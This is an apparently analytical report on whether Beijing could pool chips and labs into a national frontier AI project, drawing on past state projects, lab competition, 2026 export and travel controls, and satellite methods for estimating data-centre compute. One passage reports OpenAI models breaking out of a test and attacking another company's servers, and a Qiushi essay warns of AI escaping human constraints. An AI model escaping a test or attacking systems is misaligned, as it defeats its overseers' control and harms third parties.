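China's state-led projects have produced nuclear weapons, a space station and the world's largest high-speed rail network. They have done less well with airliners and advanced chips, where foreign rivals keep improving their products and control parts that China needs. A national AI project would share features with both groups, but it would be more like airliners and chips because the frontier keeps advancing and China is short of AI chips.

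### The whole-nation system

Chinese officials use the term "whole-nation system" for concentrating national resources on one state goal. The system dates from "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the programme that developed China's nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and first satellites from the mid-1950s. According to *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (Cheung, 2025), China was poor and could afford only a few such projects, which party leaders directed through a Central Special Commission from 1962. Deng Xiaoping later cut their funding in favour of economic growth.

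The party's Central Committee revived the idea in October 2019, when it called for a "new" whole-nation system for core technologies. A resolution of September 2022 added that the new version should use private companies and market demand as well as state budgets. Much of the work goes to "innovation consortia". Cheung counts about two dozen at the national level, including some for computing networks. State-owned enterprises lead them, and private companies are members. An AI project set up this way would put a state-owned enterprise in charge of companies that know far more about training models.

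The Central Science and Technology Commission, created in 2023, is the nearest thing to a successor to the 1962 body. It replaced four separate leadership groups, and the whole science ministry serves as its office. Its head, Ding Xuexiang, also runs the party's semiconductor group, which approves mergers and directs research money to companies. CSIS sees his two roles as a way to turn technical advances quickly into investment. The commission had approved several major projects by mid-2024, but according to Cheung, officials had announced only one, on minerals deep underground.

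Groenewegen-Lau (2024), in *Whole-of-Nation Innovation*, doubts that the new system concentrates resources much. He finds no public shortlist of priorities, and cites researchers who identified about 50 target technologies, too many for any to get special treatment. Data on research funding and patents show no clear priorities either. AI has been an official megaproject since 2017, when planners added it to a list of 15 others, so megaproject status alone doesn't give an AI project the country's chips.

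### Seven projects compared

| Project | Did the goal stay fixed? | Was there a proven design? | Main customer | Time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Yes | Abroad, but secret | Military | 1955–1964 | 10.7 billion yuan | Success |
| Crewed spaceflight | Yes | Yes | The state | 1992–2003; station in 2022 | 39 billion yuan to 2012 | Success |
| High-speed rail | Yes | Yes, for sale | State railway | 2004–2008 for the first 350 km/h line | Trillions of yuan | Success, with large debts |
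| C919 airliner | Mostly | Yes | State airlines | 2008–2023 | $49–72 billion in state support | Late, with foreign engines |
| Advanced chips | No | Partly secret | Mostly companies | 2014 to now | Funds of about 690 billion yuan | Partial success |
| EUV lithography | Mostly | Yes, but very hard to copy | Chipmakers | 2019 to now | Not public | Prototype, no chips |
| WuDao 2.0 | No | Partly | None in particular | Released 2021 | Not public | Large model, little used |

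### Bombs, spacecraft and trains

Mao Zedong's government started the nuclear programme in January 1955, and in 1958 Mao said ten years should be enough. Under guidelines issued that July, other national projects would "have to take second place". China tested an atomic bomb on 16 October 1964.

Between 1954 and 1957 the Soviet Union helped China build a research reactor, find uranium and train scientists, according to the Wilson Center, and it then began to assist with weapons directly. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* argues that the programme did not depend on this aid, since Moscow withheld important designs and China finished the bomb alone. This is a good argument that China could complete the work itself, but it doesn't show that China could have started as quickly without Soviet help. The hydrogen bomb is better evidence of independent skill. Chinese scientists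 worked out its principles and built one without foreign help, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) recounts, and tested it at full scale in June 1967, less than three years after the first Chinese atomic bomb.

*Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* credits Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the programme, with much of its efficiency. Nie left technical decisions to the scientists and, with other leaders, shielded them from Mao's political campaigns. Without this protection, the programme might have collapsed. In the 1957 campaign, the party branded 30% of Peking University's physics graduates as "rightists" and sent them to the countryside. The navy's project to launch ballistic missiles from submarines had less protection and suffered much more.

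The bomb was also expensive. In *What Has Their Bomb Cost the Chinese?* (1966), Barnett, an American army engineer, estimated that it cost $2.5 billion from 1957 to 1964, although other estimates he collected ranged from $250 million to $6.8 billion. China had a catastrophic famine during those years, and Barnett calculated that about the same money would have bought 38 fertiliser plants, enough to meet the lowest estimate of the country's fertiliser needs.

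Barnett's figure is about 0.7% of the $340 billion he gave for China's economic output over the period. The later figure of 10.7 billion yuan is about 1.3% at the exchange rate he used. The same shares of today's economy of about $20 trillion a year would be roughly $150 billion to $250 billion a year. That is several times the $60 billion a year in the reported plan for a national network of AI data centres, but only a fifth to a third of what the largest American cloud companies planned to spend in 2026.

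Crewed spaceflight shows how patient the state can be. Project 921 began in September 1992 to put people in space and then run a permanent station, according to CSIS's *What's Driving China's Race to Build a Space Station?*. The first astronaut flew in 2003, more than four decades after the first Soviet and American flights. *China's Human Spaceflight Program* (Smith, 2013, updated in 2026) describes the early pace as "measured", with only six crewed launches between 2003 and 2021. China finished the station in 2022.

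The programme was cheap compared with the bomb. Spaceflight Now reported an official total of 39 billion yuan (about $6.1 billion) for the first 20 years, half of it for learning to dock spacecraft in orbit. China next aims to land people on the Moon by 2030, but in November 2026 the Long March-10 rocket for that mission had not yet made its verification flight, according to Xinhua's *China steadily advances lunar exploration endeavors* (2026).

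This pace was acceptable because a space station works just as well if another country built one decades earlier. But a language model that is even two years late has to compete with much better ones.

High-speed rail developed faster because China could buy the technology. In 2004 the railway ministry invited foreign train makers to bid, on condition that they shared their designs with Chinese factories. As the only buyer in an enormous market, the ministry could make Siemens, Kawasaki, Alstom and Bombardier compete for its orders. Trains began running at 350 km/h between Beijing and Tianjin in 2008, and by the end of 2025 the high-speed network was more than 50,000 km long.

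China's high-speed rail program had serious failures. A train collision near Wenzhou killed 40 people in 2011, a court later convicted the railway minister of taking bribes, and the national railway owes around 6 trillion yuan. A private company would probably have stopped building long before its debts reached that level.

### An airliner that still needs foreign engines

The state founded the aircraft maker COMAC in 2008 to compete with the Boeing 737 and Airbus A320. Its C919 was supposed to reach airlines in 2016 but did not carry its first paying passengers until May 2023. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at CSIS, estimated in 2020 that COMAC had received $49 billion to $72 billion in state-related support.

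COMAC had state airlines as customers, and the basic design of a narrow-body jet was well known, but the parts were a difficulty. An American-French joint venture makes the engines, and in 2025 the US government stopped their export for several weeks during a trade dispute. A 2019 study by the Chinese Academy of Engineering, described by Cheung, listed aircraft engines among the five industries in which China was furthest behind. Meanwhile, Airbus and Boeing brought out more efficient versions of the aircraft COMAC was trying to match.

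The C919 flies, and state airlines will probably keep buying it, but it has not yet made China independent of foreign aircraft technology.

### Semiconductors

Of these cases, the chip effort is the most similar to a national AI project and the least encouraging. China is trying to make a whole industry self-reliant while foreign companies keep advancing. When the first national chip fund opened in 2014, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was starting mass production of 20-nanometre chips (a smaller number means a newer generation). TSMC reached 7 nanometres in 2018 and 2 nanometres in late 2025.

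Beijing has set up three national funds to invest in chip companies. They raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, nearly $100 billion in total. The money helped Chinese companies become competitive in several areas, including some kinds of memory. SMIC's 7-nanometre chips of 2022 surprised many experts, as CSIS notes. They came four years after TSMC reached the same generation, and SMIC made them with older machines by printing each fine layer in several passes.

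But officials had also hoped that China would make 70% of the chips it used by 2025, and most outside estimates put the share well below half. According to an official assessment that Cheung cites, China will still trail the world's leaders in integrated circuits in 2030 but will catch up in civilian aircraft.

The best-known failure is Hongxin Semiconductor (HSMC), founded in Wuhan in 2017 to make 14-nanometre and then 7-nanometre chips. Its founders had no experience of chipmaking, but the company planned to invest 128 billion yuan and recruited a former head of research at TSMC as chief executive. It held a ceremony for the arrival of its first advanced lithography machine and soon mortgaged the machine to a bank. It ran out of money in 2020. The local government took over the company and dismissed the staff the next year, before the factory had made a chip.

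HSMC was a local project, so it is poor evidence of what Beijing can do when it takes charge directly. It more closely resembles the rush by local governments to build AI data centres. The corruption cases are harder to dismiss because they involved the national fund. In 2022 investigators detained the fund's president, Ding Wenwu, and several people who had managed its investments. In 2025 a court gave a suspended death sentence to Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip company that the fund had backed.

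China has done worse with chips than with trains, more because of limited access to foreign technology than because of corruption. It could buy train technology from four competing suppliers, but only one company makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and that company isn't allowed to sell them to China. Corruption wasted money, but it can't be the main reason for the difference, since the railway minister was corrupt too.

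### The secret lithography project

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines use light to print the finest circuits on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them commercially. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), a secret government project completed a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen in early 2025. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

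The project resembles the nuclear programme more than the chip funds do. The state runs it, and Huawei coordinates companies and research institutes with thousands of engineers. The team in Shenzhen includes former ASML engineers, some of whom work under false names. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography machines while a camera films each graduate's desk. The project buys parts from old ASML machines on the second-hand market, but it has struggled to replace the mirrors and other optics that the German company Zeiss makes for ASML.

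The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. The schedule seems to have slipped already. CSIS had earlier cited reports that Huawei was aiming for production in 2026 and large volumes in 2027. ASML took 18 years to go from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. Even the 2030 date would give China less than a third of that time, although copying a machine that already works helps.

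In August 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described a prototype that had made no chips. In October the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source with a claimed 90% of its parts made in China. Its output was 15 watts, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026), while ASML's commercial machines use 250 watts or more. The company hopes to start mass production in three to five years. Experts cited in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. They suspect such announcements are meant partly to attract funding and to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless.

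Ahn Jin-ho, a South Korean EUV specialist, told Jo that China had made similar claims about an older kind of machine, deep-ultraviolet (DUV), but that he had yet to hear of its use in mass production. China has made some progress on DUV, however. Potkin reported in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* that a state-owned company, Aishengna, began manufacturing an advanced model in July 2026. It planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML makes about 130 machines of this kind a year, according to James. Aishengna took over engineers from companies including Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, which had worked on lithography since 2002.

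The DUV case suggests that the state eventually produces the technology it wants, but decades later and at first in small numbers, which would be a disadvantage in an AI race.

 

### WuDao and the state's own AI models

The nearest precedent in AI is WuDao 2.0, released in June 2021 by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the science ministry and the city of Beijing support. The model had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, and for a while it was the largest language model anyone had announced. But it was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each input, so it took less computing to train than its size suggests.

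It never became a widely used product, and the number of parameters, the measure on which the academy had done well, soon mattered much less. Within a year, researchers at DeepMind had shown that developers got better results from smaller models trained on more text. ChatGPT then showed how much training after pretraining could add.

Two of the people behind WuDao had more success with their companies than with the model. Tang Jie, who led the work, had co-founded the company now called Z.ai, and Yang Zhilin, another contributor, founded Moonshot in 2023. Both companies are now among China's leading AI developers. The academy turned to smaller open models, software tools and AI for robots. State support helped train the researchers, but companies built the competitive models, although Z.ai had some money from state investors.

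*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes another state-backed model, Zidong Taichu, which has lasted longer. An institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences developed it with Huawei and others. The first version appeared in 2021, and the third has a claimed 100 billion parameters. The Wuhan computing centre that hosts it had 400 petaflops in September 2024, equal to about 400 Nvidia H100 chips if the figure is for 16-bit numbers. OpenAI's largest training run that year used the equivalent of 100,000 H100s.

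Neither model was built with a large share of the country's chips, so neither shows what the state could do with one. State institutes also may not want to use that many chips for a language model. Hannas and colleagues report that the main state-funded groups working towards AGI are also exploring systems that learn by acting in a real or simulated environment. One group advertises its approach as "small data, big tasks".

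### The failures that people forget

Famous successes give too favourable a picture of the whole-nation system, because failed projects are easier to forget. Three of the projects above followed earlier Chinese attempts that failed. The military chose 19 trainee astronauts in 1971 for a spacecraft called Shuguang, then abandoned the programme. Engineers in Shanghai flew a large airliner, the Y-10, in 1980, but the government ended the project a few years later. A Chinese-designed train, the China Star, reached 321 km/h in 2002 but lost out to the imported designs.

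A fairer test starts from a list drawn up before anyone knew the results. In 2018 the newspaper Science and Technology Daily listed 35 "chokepoint" technologies that other countries controlled. Cheung reports that a 2023 review by Chinese media found that 14 were still chokepoints, which would mean that China had solved 60% of them in five years. That would be impressive, but the state controls the media that assessed its progress. Cheung also reports that China has more large scientific facilities than any other country, but that only a handful are world-class.

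Selection bias can also make China's record look worse than it is. Critics of Chinese industrial policy often cite HSMC, which was an unusually bad company. Outsiders also may not hear of a secret project until it has something to show, as with the EUV prototype.

### Would a frontier AI project fit the pattern?

The nuclear scientists had nine years to reach a target that stood still. If a national AI project took 18 months from the decision to the finished model, and frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the frontier would meanwhile have grown about elevenfold:

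5^1.5 ≈ 11

The leadership could avoid this problem by choosing a fixed goal. For example, a model that can find serious flaws in a rival's software might be useful to the military even if American companies had a better one. The state would be the customer, so the model would not have to win users from ChatGPT. This kind of project fits the record best. However, American defenders with newer models might have repaired many of the flaws by the time the model was ready.

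Another difference is who employs the experts. In 1955 China's physicists worked for the state, whereas its best AI researchers now work for companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. The lithography effort shows that the state can still assemble a team. It offered signing bonuses that started at 3 million to 5 million yuan, and Aishengna absorbed engineers from competing companies. But many of the ASML veterans had recently retired, so China lost nothing by hiring them, whereas taking researchers from DeepSeek would weaken one of the country's best labs.

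The project would also depend on chips that foreign governments restrict. China had its own uranium for its nuclear weapons program and could buy foreign trains for high-speed rail. Pooling existing AI chips would avoid part of this problem, because the chips are already in the country and a training run takes months instead of decades. A single run would be less exposed to new controls than the state aircraft maker COMAC is. The project would be much more exposed if it had to train a larger model every year.

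The best argument on the other side is that researchers have published the basic methods for training large models, and several Chinese companies have used them to train models only months behind the best American ones. Groenewegen-Lau finds that China is very good at scaling up proven technology and weakest at turning its own inventions into products. Much of the work of training a larger model is scaling up, so by this reasoning an AI project is more like high-speed rail than like EUV lithography, where the knowledge of how to build the machine is secret.

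That seems right for a model built with year-old methods. It is less convincing for a frontier model, since American companies no longer publish many of their newest methods. The record therefore gives good reason to think that a state project could produce a strong model, but much less reason to think it would be the best in the world.

The state can also bear losses that would ruin a company. A training run on half of China's chips would use $3.2 billion to $6.5 billion worth of chip time, roughly a tenth of the support that Kennedy estimated for COMAC. Beijing could pay for several failed runs, but each would occupy the chips for months, during which the best American models would improve further.

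## Would Beijing want one project, and would the firms cooperate?

In 2026 the Chinese government tightened its control over the country's AI companies. It made leading researchers ask permission to travel abroad, and it proposed export controls on the most powerful models. These measures keep technology and people in China, but neither moves the companies towards a merger. Officially, the government still expects many companies to compete.

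### "AI Plus" and AGI

The clearest statement of the leadership's goals is the "AI Plus" policy, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025. It calls for AI throughout science, industry, consumer products and public administration, and sets targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet both targets with models a year behind the best, but it would struggle if half its chips were busy with one training run, because factories and hospitals that adopt AI need chips to run the models.

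*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) argues that the party pursues AGI and wide use of AI together, with each supporting the other, so an emphasis on wide use should not be read as indifference to the frontier. The paper's evidence is a series of documents. A 2017 national plan listed "general" AI among its research topics. The city of Beijing backed a new institute for AGI in 2020 and called in 2023 for pooling compute from several cloud providers. In April 2025, Xi Jinping urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI.

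Johnson shows that officials take AGI seriously, but important parts of the argument rely on inference. Xi did not use the term AGI in the 2018 speech that Johnson treats as a turning point, and Johnson calls the 2025 speech only a "tacit" endorsement. The Chinese word for "general" can also mean "general-purpose", so a plan for general models may refer only to models that do many jobs, as ChatGPT does. According to the official account, the 2025 speech also called for companies to lead innovation.

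A government can want AGI without wanting a single project. Johnson describes a state that builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products. Yu calls a similar arrangement managed pluralism and sums it up with an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show." The state plans the power stations and data centres, trains researchers and guarantees some demand for Chinese chips through its purchasing rules, while companies compete with one another. Johnson sees much more central direction than Yu does, but neither describes a merger.

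### Competition among the labs

Three American companies compete at the frontier, while dozens of Chinese companies make competitive models, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). Many of the Chinese companies started in other businesses. Xiaomi, best known for phones, released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within a year they handled nearly a fifth of the text processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. In October 2026, The Information described three newcomers: Xiaomi, Meituan and the game developer miHoYo.

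Gul considers this a strength, because China would stay in the race even if one or two companies failed badly. A planner might well agree that, when nobody knows which method will work best, keeping ten labs with different methods is safer than merging them and betting on one. But separate labs use up compute repeating one another's experiments, and none has enough chips for the very largest runs.

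*Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) gives a less flattering account of the competition among Chinese AI companies. Chinese commentators call it "involution", meaning a struggle so intense that it leaves the whole industry worse off. ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99% in May 2024, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later, DeepSeek made a 75% price cut permanent. Companies poach one another's researchers, and more than 30 provincial governments fund rival champions. Lin concludes that market forces drive Chinese AI as much as the state does, and that Beijing struggles to impose order.

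This evidence could support either side. A merger would go against the way the industry works, but a government that sees wasted money and vanishing profits also has a reason to reduce the number of companies. Letting weak labs fail is much easier for Beijing than merging strong ones, and the market is already driving some companies out. Asia Society reports that exhibitors showed more than 100 models at Shanghai's main AI conference in 2025 and far fewer in 2026.

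Local officials would also have reasons to resist. According to Asia Society, their superiors judge them on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. A province that lost its best lab to a national project would probably do worse on most of these. Lin notes that Anhui's plan gives competition with other regions as the reason for its AI investments. Provinces cannot veto a Politburo decision, but they could be slow to hand over a company they had spent years supporting.

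### What the companies would lose

DeepSeek shows how much money now depends on the labs remaining separate companies. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) puts its value at 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion) after a funding round that reportedly raised about 105.5 billion yuan. The company is preparing to list in Shanghai, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026). Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into the previous round. If the state ordered DeepSeek to share its chips and methods with its rivals, investors would have to guess how much of the company's value remained.

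Asia Society describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned, but the known state holdings are small. The new investors together own 17.3% of the company, and the state carrier China Mobile supplied about 7.7% of their money:

0.077 × 0.173 ≈ 0.013, or 1.3% of DeepSeek

China Telecom also invested, and a national AI fund joined the previous round. Liang, Tencent and the battery maker CATL supplied about 35 billion of that round's 50 billion yuan, leaving at most 15 billion for the fund and the other investors. The state has plenty of influence over DeepSeek, but that influence doesn't come from ownership.

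The firms would also worry about losing foreign sales. Asia Society reports that Chinese labs earn little at home from text models and depend increasingly on customers abroad. Companies that plan to expand overseas often refuse state investment because state ownership can put off foreign customers. Joining a national AI project would put those customers off much more.

### Keeping models and researchers in China

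In June and July 2026, officials from the commerce ministry and the state planning agency held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies. They discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). They also considered treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who could fund start-ups. Officials feared that Washington might use Mythos against China, because the Anthropic model is very good at finding flaws in software.

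The rules that followed were milder. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models and computing clusters. Most AI technology would remain free to export, and companies could still sell access to their models through apps and websites, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, gives the thresholds for large models: more than 10²⁶ operations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten. The compute threshold is about ten times what Meituan used to train LongCat-2.0. According to Zhou Li's *从技术变革到全球治理* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and came fourth in one broad ranking, so it would pass the other two thresholds. The controls would not cover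 K3, because Moonshot has already published its weights, but they might well cover its successor.

By late October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered under the new system and received permission to release open models and license their technology abroad, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. A government that planned to absorb DeepSeek into a secret project would have little reason to grant it that permission. The controls could still help such a project later, because companies that want to export their largest models would have to tell the state about them.

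The restrictions on researchers go further. Top AI staff at private companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek already needed approval to leave the country, and in September the authorities extended the requirement to some of their spouses and children, according to Newtalk (2026), citing Bloomberg. China had previously applied such limits mainly to executives of state companies and scientists in sensitive fields. New rules also allow exit bans on people officials consider a threat to "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

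These restrictions would make it easier to draft researchers into a state project, but the more obvious motive is fear of losing them to the United States. In April Beijing ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, and then investigated other start-ups that had moved abroad.

### The *Qiushi* essay

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems build better AI systems, so progress keeps speeding up. Anyone who expects one has a strong argument for a single national project, because a lead of a few months could become permanent.

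In November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, by the blogger jacquesthibs (2026), Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

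But Qing Yuan treats the explosion as a danger to everyone and does not suggest that China should try to reach it first. The essay proposes international rules, shared safety tools and cooperation on uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief. It calls for neither a national project nor a slowdown. In July, after OpenAI models had broken out of a test and attacked another company's servers, Zhong Yan (2026) wrote on *Qiushi*'s website that refusing to develop AI was not the answer.

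The essay is therefore evidence of what party theorists now discuss, but only weak evidence of what the leadership plans. Even if Xi shared the fears described in it, the effect on policy would be hard to predict. Leaders who worry about losing control of AI might want all frontier research in one closely supervised lab, or they might avoid a crash programme altogether.

Xi's speech at the Shanghai conference in July suggests that he does not see AI as a race. Kristy Loke, writing for Asia Society, finds that its emphasis on openness implicitly rejects the belief that a few months' lead is decisive. Chinese company leaders talk about AI that improves itself, and Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training". But jacquesthibs has the impression that these leaders expect AI to match human abilities and don't take seriously the possibility that it could far surpass them. If that changed,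 Beijing would see a much stronger case for one project.

### Could the state force the companies?

The leadership has the power to make the companies take part. Under a 2010 law on defence mobilisation, the state can requisition private property once it has declared a mobilisation. In ordinary times it controls licences, land, electricity, bank loans and stock-market listings, and the party has committees inside large private companies. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how Beijing used such powers between 2020 and 2022. Officials stopped the financial company Ant Group from listing at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in the United States. State bodies also took board seats at some technology companies.

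### What orders cannot secure

Chips are easier to seize than the knowledge of how to use them. Much of what makes a lab good is tacit knowledge, which its staff have gained from experience and never written down. An engineer may recognise from the shape of a curve that a training run is about to fail, or know which promising data mixtures gave poor results. Many of China's best AI researchers learned their trade at large technology companies or private start-ups after ChatGPT appeared, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by InternetUA (2026). An exit ban keeps these researchers in China, but it can't make them share what they know with rival firms.

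Secrecy between labs may be a fairly small problem, because researchers move between Chinese labs so often that much of the knowledge has already spread, and several of the best labs publish their models and methods. But the labs probably still keep secret whatever they think gives them an advantage, so the people running a national project would want those secrets most.

The companies would also have good reason to under-report their chips. If the state took half of whatever each company declared, a company with 200,000 H100e that declared only 120,000 would lose 60,000 instead of 100,000. Smuggled chips and chips held by subsidiaries would be the easiest to leave out. Local governments have reason to over-report, because they have won credit for the petaflops they installed. A planner who added up both sets of figures would probably think China had fewer good chips and more usable weak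 ones than it does. Inspectors could check electricity bills and count servers, but doing this at hundreds of sites would take months.

Effort is even harder to check. A company could send its second-best engineers, or offer its oldest servers and keep the new ones for its own models. If a training run on mixed chips stopped, the project's managers would struggle to tell whether a company was holding back or the hardware had failed. Patriotism, money and fear would all encourage companies to cooperate, and the state could offer members the finished model in return. But a company that expected to receive the model anyway would gain by letting the others do most of the work.

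These problems matter less if the project takes over one whole lab and gives it other companies' chips. The team would already know how to work together, and the state would need only hardware from the other companies. But those companies would object more, because their chips would be helping a competitor.

### Events that might change the choice

*AI 2027* uses a visible American breakthrough as the trigger, but Beijing's past reactions to American advances don't fit that story well. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, just after the first major US chip controls, Chinese leaders had good reason to feel behind. Singer and Sheehan find that they responded by loosening control. Regulators softened strict draft rules for generative AI after scholars objected and companies such as Baidu lobbied against them. Singer and Sheehan see this as part of a cycle in which Beijing gives companies more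 freedom when it feels technologically weak and tightens control when it feels strong.

Mythos was a second test, and this time Beijing tightened control, at least over exports and travel. But it left several companies to develop their own answers to Mythos. According to Zhou Li's figures, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has since scored higher than Mythos 5 on one benchmark for finding software flaws. As long as separate labs can catch up within months, the leadership has little reason to merge them. It would have a much stronger reason if American AI began to improve itself so quickly that the gap grew every month and no Chinese lab could explain how.

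Losing access to chips abroad would put pressure on the labs sooner. If many foreign data centres fail to get licences under the new US rule on rented chips, labs that train abroad will need chips at home, where companies already compete for them. Asia Society's Alvin Wang Graylin judged in August that the shortage had become "a managed condition rather than a crisis", but that was before the new rule. A worse shortage would strengthen the case for concentrating chips but make each company more reluctant to give any up.

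A crisis over Taiwan would change the politics most. The government could invoke its mobilisation powers, and sanctions might already have driven away the foreign customers and investors the companies now want to keep. But the armed forces would also want chips for intelligence, cyber operations and planning, and most of that work is inference rather than training. A war that people expected to last weeks would be a poor time to start a training run that takes months. A long stand-off without fighting, but with foreign supplies cut, seems more likely to produce a single project.

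### Favouring two or three labs

Giving two or three labs first claim on new chips would be easier for Beijing than merging all the labs. It would not have to take chips away from anyone, and each favoured lab could keep its own staff, software and shareholders. Paul Triolo, also writing for Asia Society, expects the government to work with SMIC, Huawei and other chip designers to divide up new production capacity. Extending this kind of allocation from chip designers to AI labs would be a fairly small step.

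Huawei's 2026 output of chips suitable for training is about 500,000 H100e. Half of that, divided equally among three labs, would give each a uniform cluster of about 83,000 H100e. The labs would still be far behind the American companies in total compute, but China would keep some of the competition that Gul considers its strength.

DeepSeek would be an obvious choice for a single project. China Mobile and China Telecom, the two carriers that invested in it, are due to run most of the state's planned network of AI data centres, so they could reserve space there for its models. The published terms of the investment don't give DeepSeek a right to that space. Tencent is one of DeepSeek's largest outside investors, so Alibaba and ByteDance would probably see any special treatment of DeepSeek as help for a rival and ask for the same.

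## How would outsiders notice a pooled national project?

Outsiders would probably notice a pooled project first through its effect on Chinese companies. Pooling chips that are already installed would require little construction, but it would take computing power away from paying customers, who would soon complain. A new campus would be much easier to see from space. By December 2026 several of the expected signs had appeared, but a chip shortage and fear of losing technology would produce most of them anyway.

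### Construction, power and fibre

The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, needs a few thousand construction workers and enough electricity for the population of Seattle, based on figures in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Free satellite images can show land clearing, so outsiders could have more than a year's warning of a new campus on that scale.

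Cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation distinguish an AI data centre from other large buildings. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a building surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse. Chinese substations are harder to recognise because many are indoors, with only the cables visible.

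A cluster of large data centres is weak evidence of a national project, because local governments have spent years attracting many owners to the same places. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* describes Gui'an in Guizhou province, where Tencent, Huawei and Apple all opened sites, and Horinger, where China Telecom began building in 2011. Several companies leaving neighbouring data centres while the cooling fans kept running would be stronger evidence, because it would suggest that someone else was using the computers.

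Satellites would be least useful for a pool of existing clusters. At Horinger's ratio of computing to power, a cluster of 10,000 average Chinese cards uses only about 8 megawatts (MW). The Federation of American Scientists focused on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings in cities. Most of the buildings would also look the same after the state took over the chips.

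Outsiders might not see new fibre either, because even a 10 Tbit/s link needs only part of one fibre pair, and a carrier could often add it to an existing cable. Orders for optical equipment might reveal the upgrade some months before a run, but they could be hard to distinguish from routine orders because China is already linking its computing hubs for ordinary customers. Observers can also easily mistake a general-purpose network for one giant computer. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, for example, calls the 40-city research network described earlier a "strategic weapon".

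### From cooling fans to chip numbers

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system indicates how much power the chips can draw. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to estimate that power from satellite images. Analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure their fans. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products estimates each unit's cooling capacity.

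One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model put their total capacity at 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Some of that capacity removes heat from lighting and power supplies, so analysts divide by a "cooling overhead" to get the power available for computing equipment (IT power). With an assumed overhead of 1.1, the calculation is:

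210.5 MW ÷ 1.1 ≈ 191 MW

The next step is to divide by the power that each chip needs. Epoch AI often multiplies the chip's own power by 1.74 to allow for the rest of the server and the network. For chips that use 1,000 watts each:

191 MW ÷ (1,000 W × 1.74) ≈ 110,000 chips

Multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed gives the site's computing power, which analysts convert to H100e.

The true cooling capacity could in theory be twice or half the model's figure, but the model's results have fallen between 77% and 118% of other estimates for the same sites. That range makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference data. Epoch AI's broader analysis suggests that 80% of IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which would mean a range of 137 to 268 MW for the Omaha example.

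Misidentifying the type of cooling system can cause a much larger error. Analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside.

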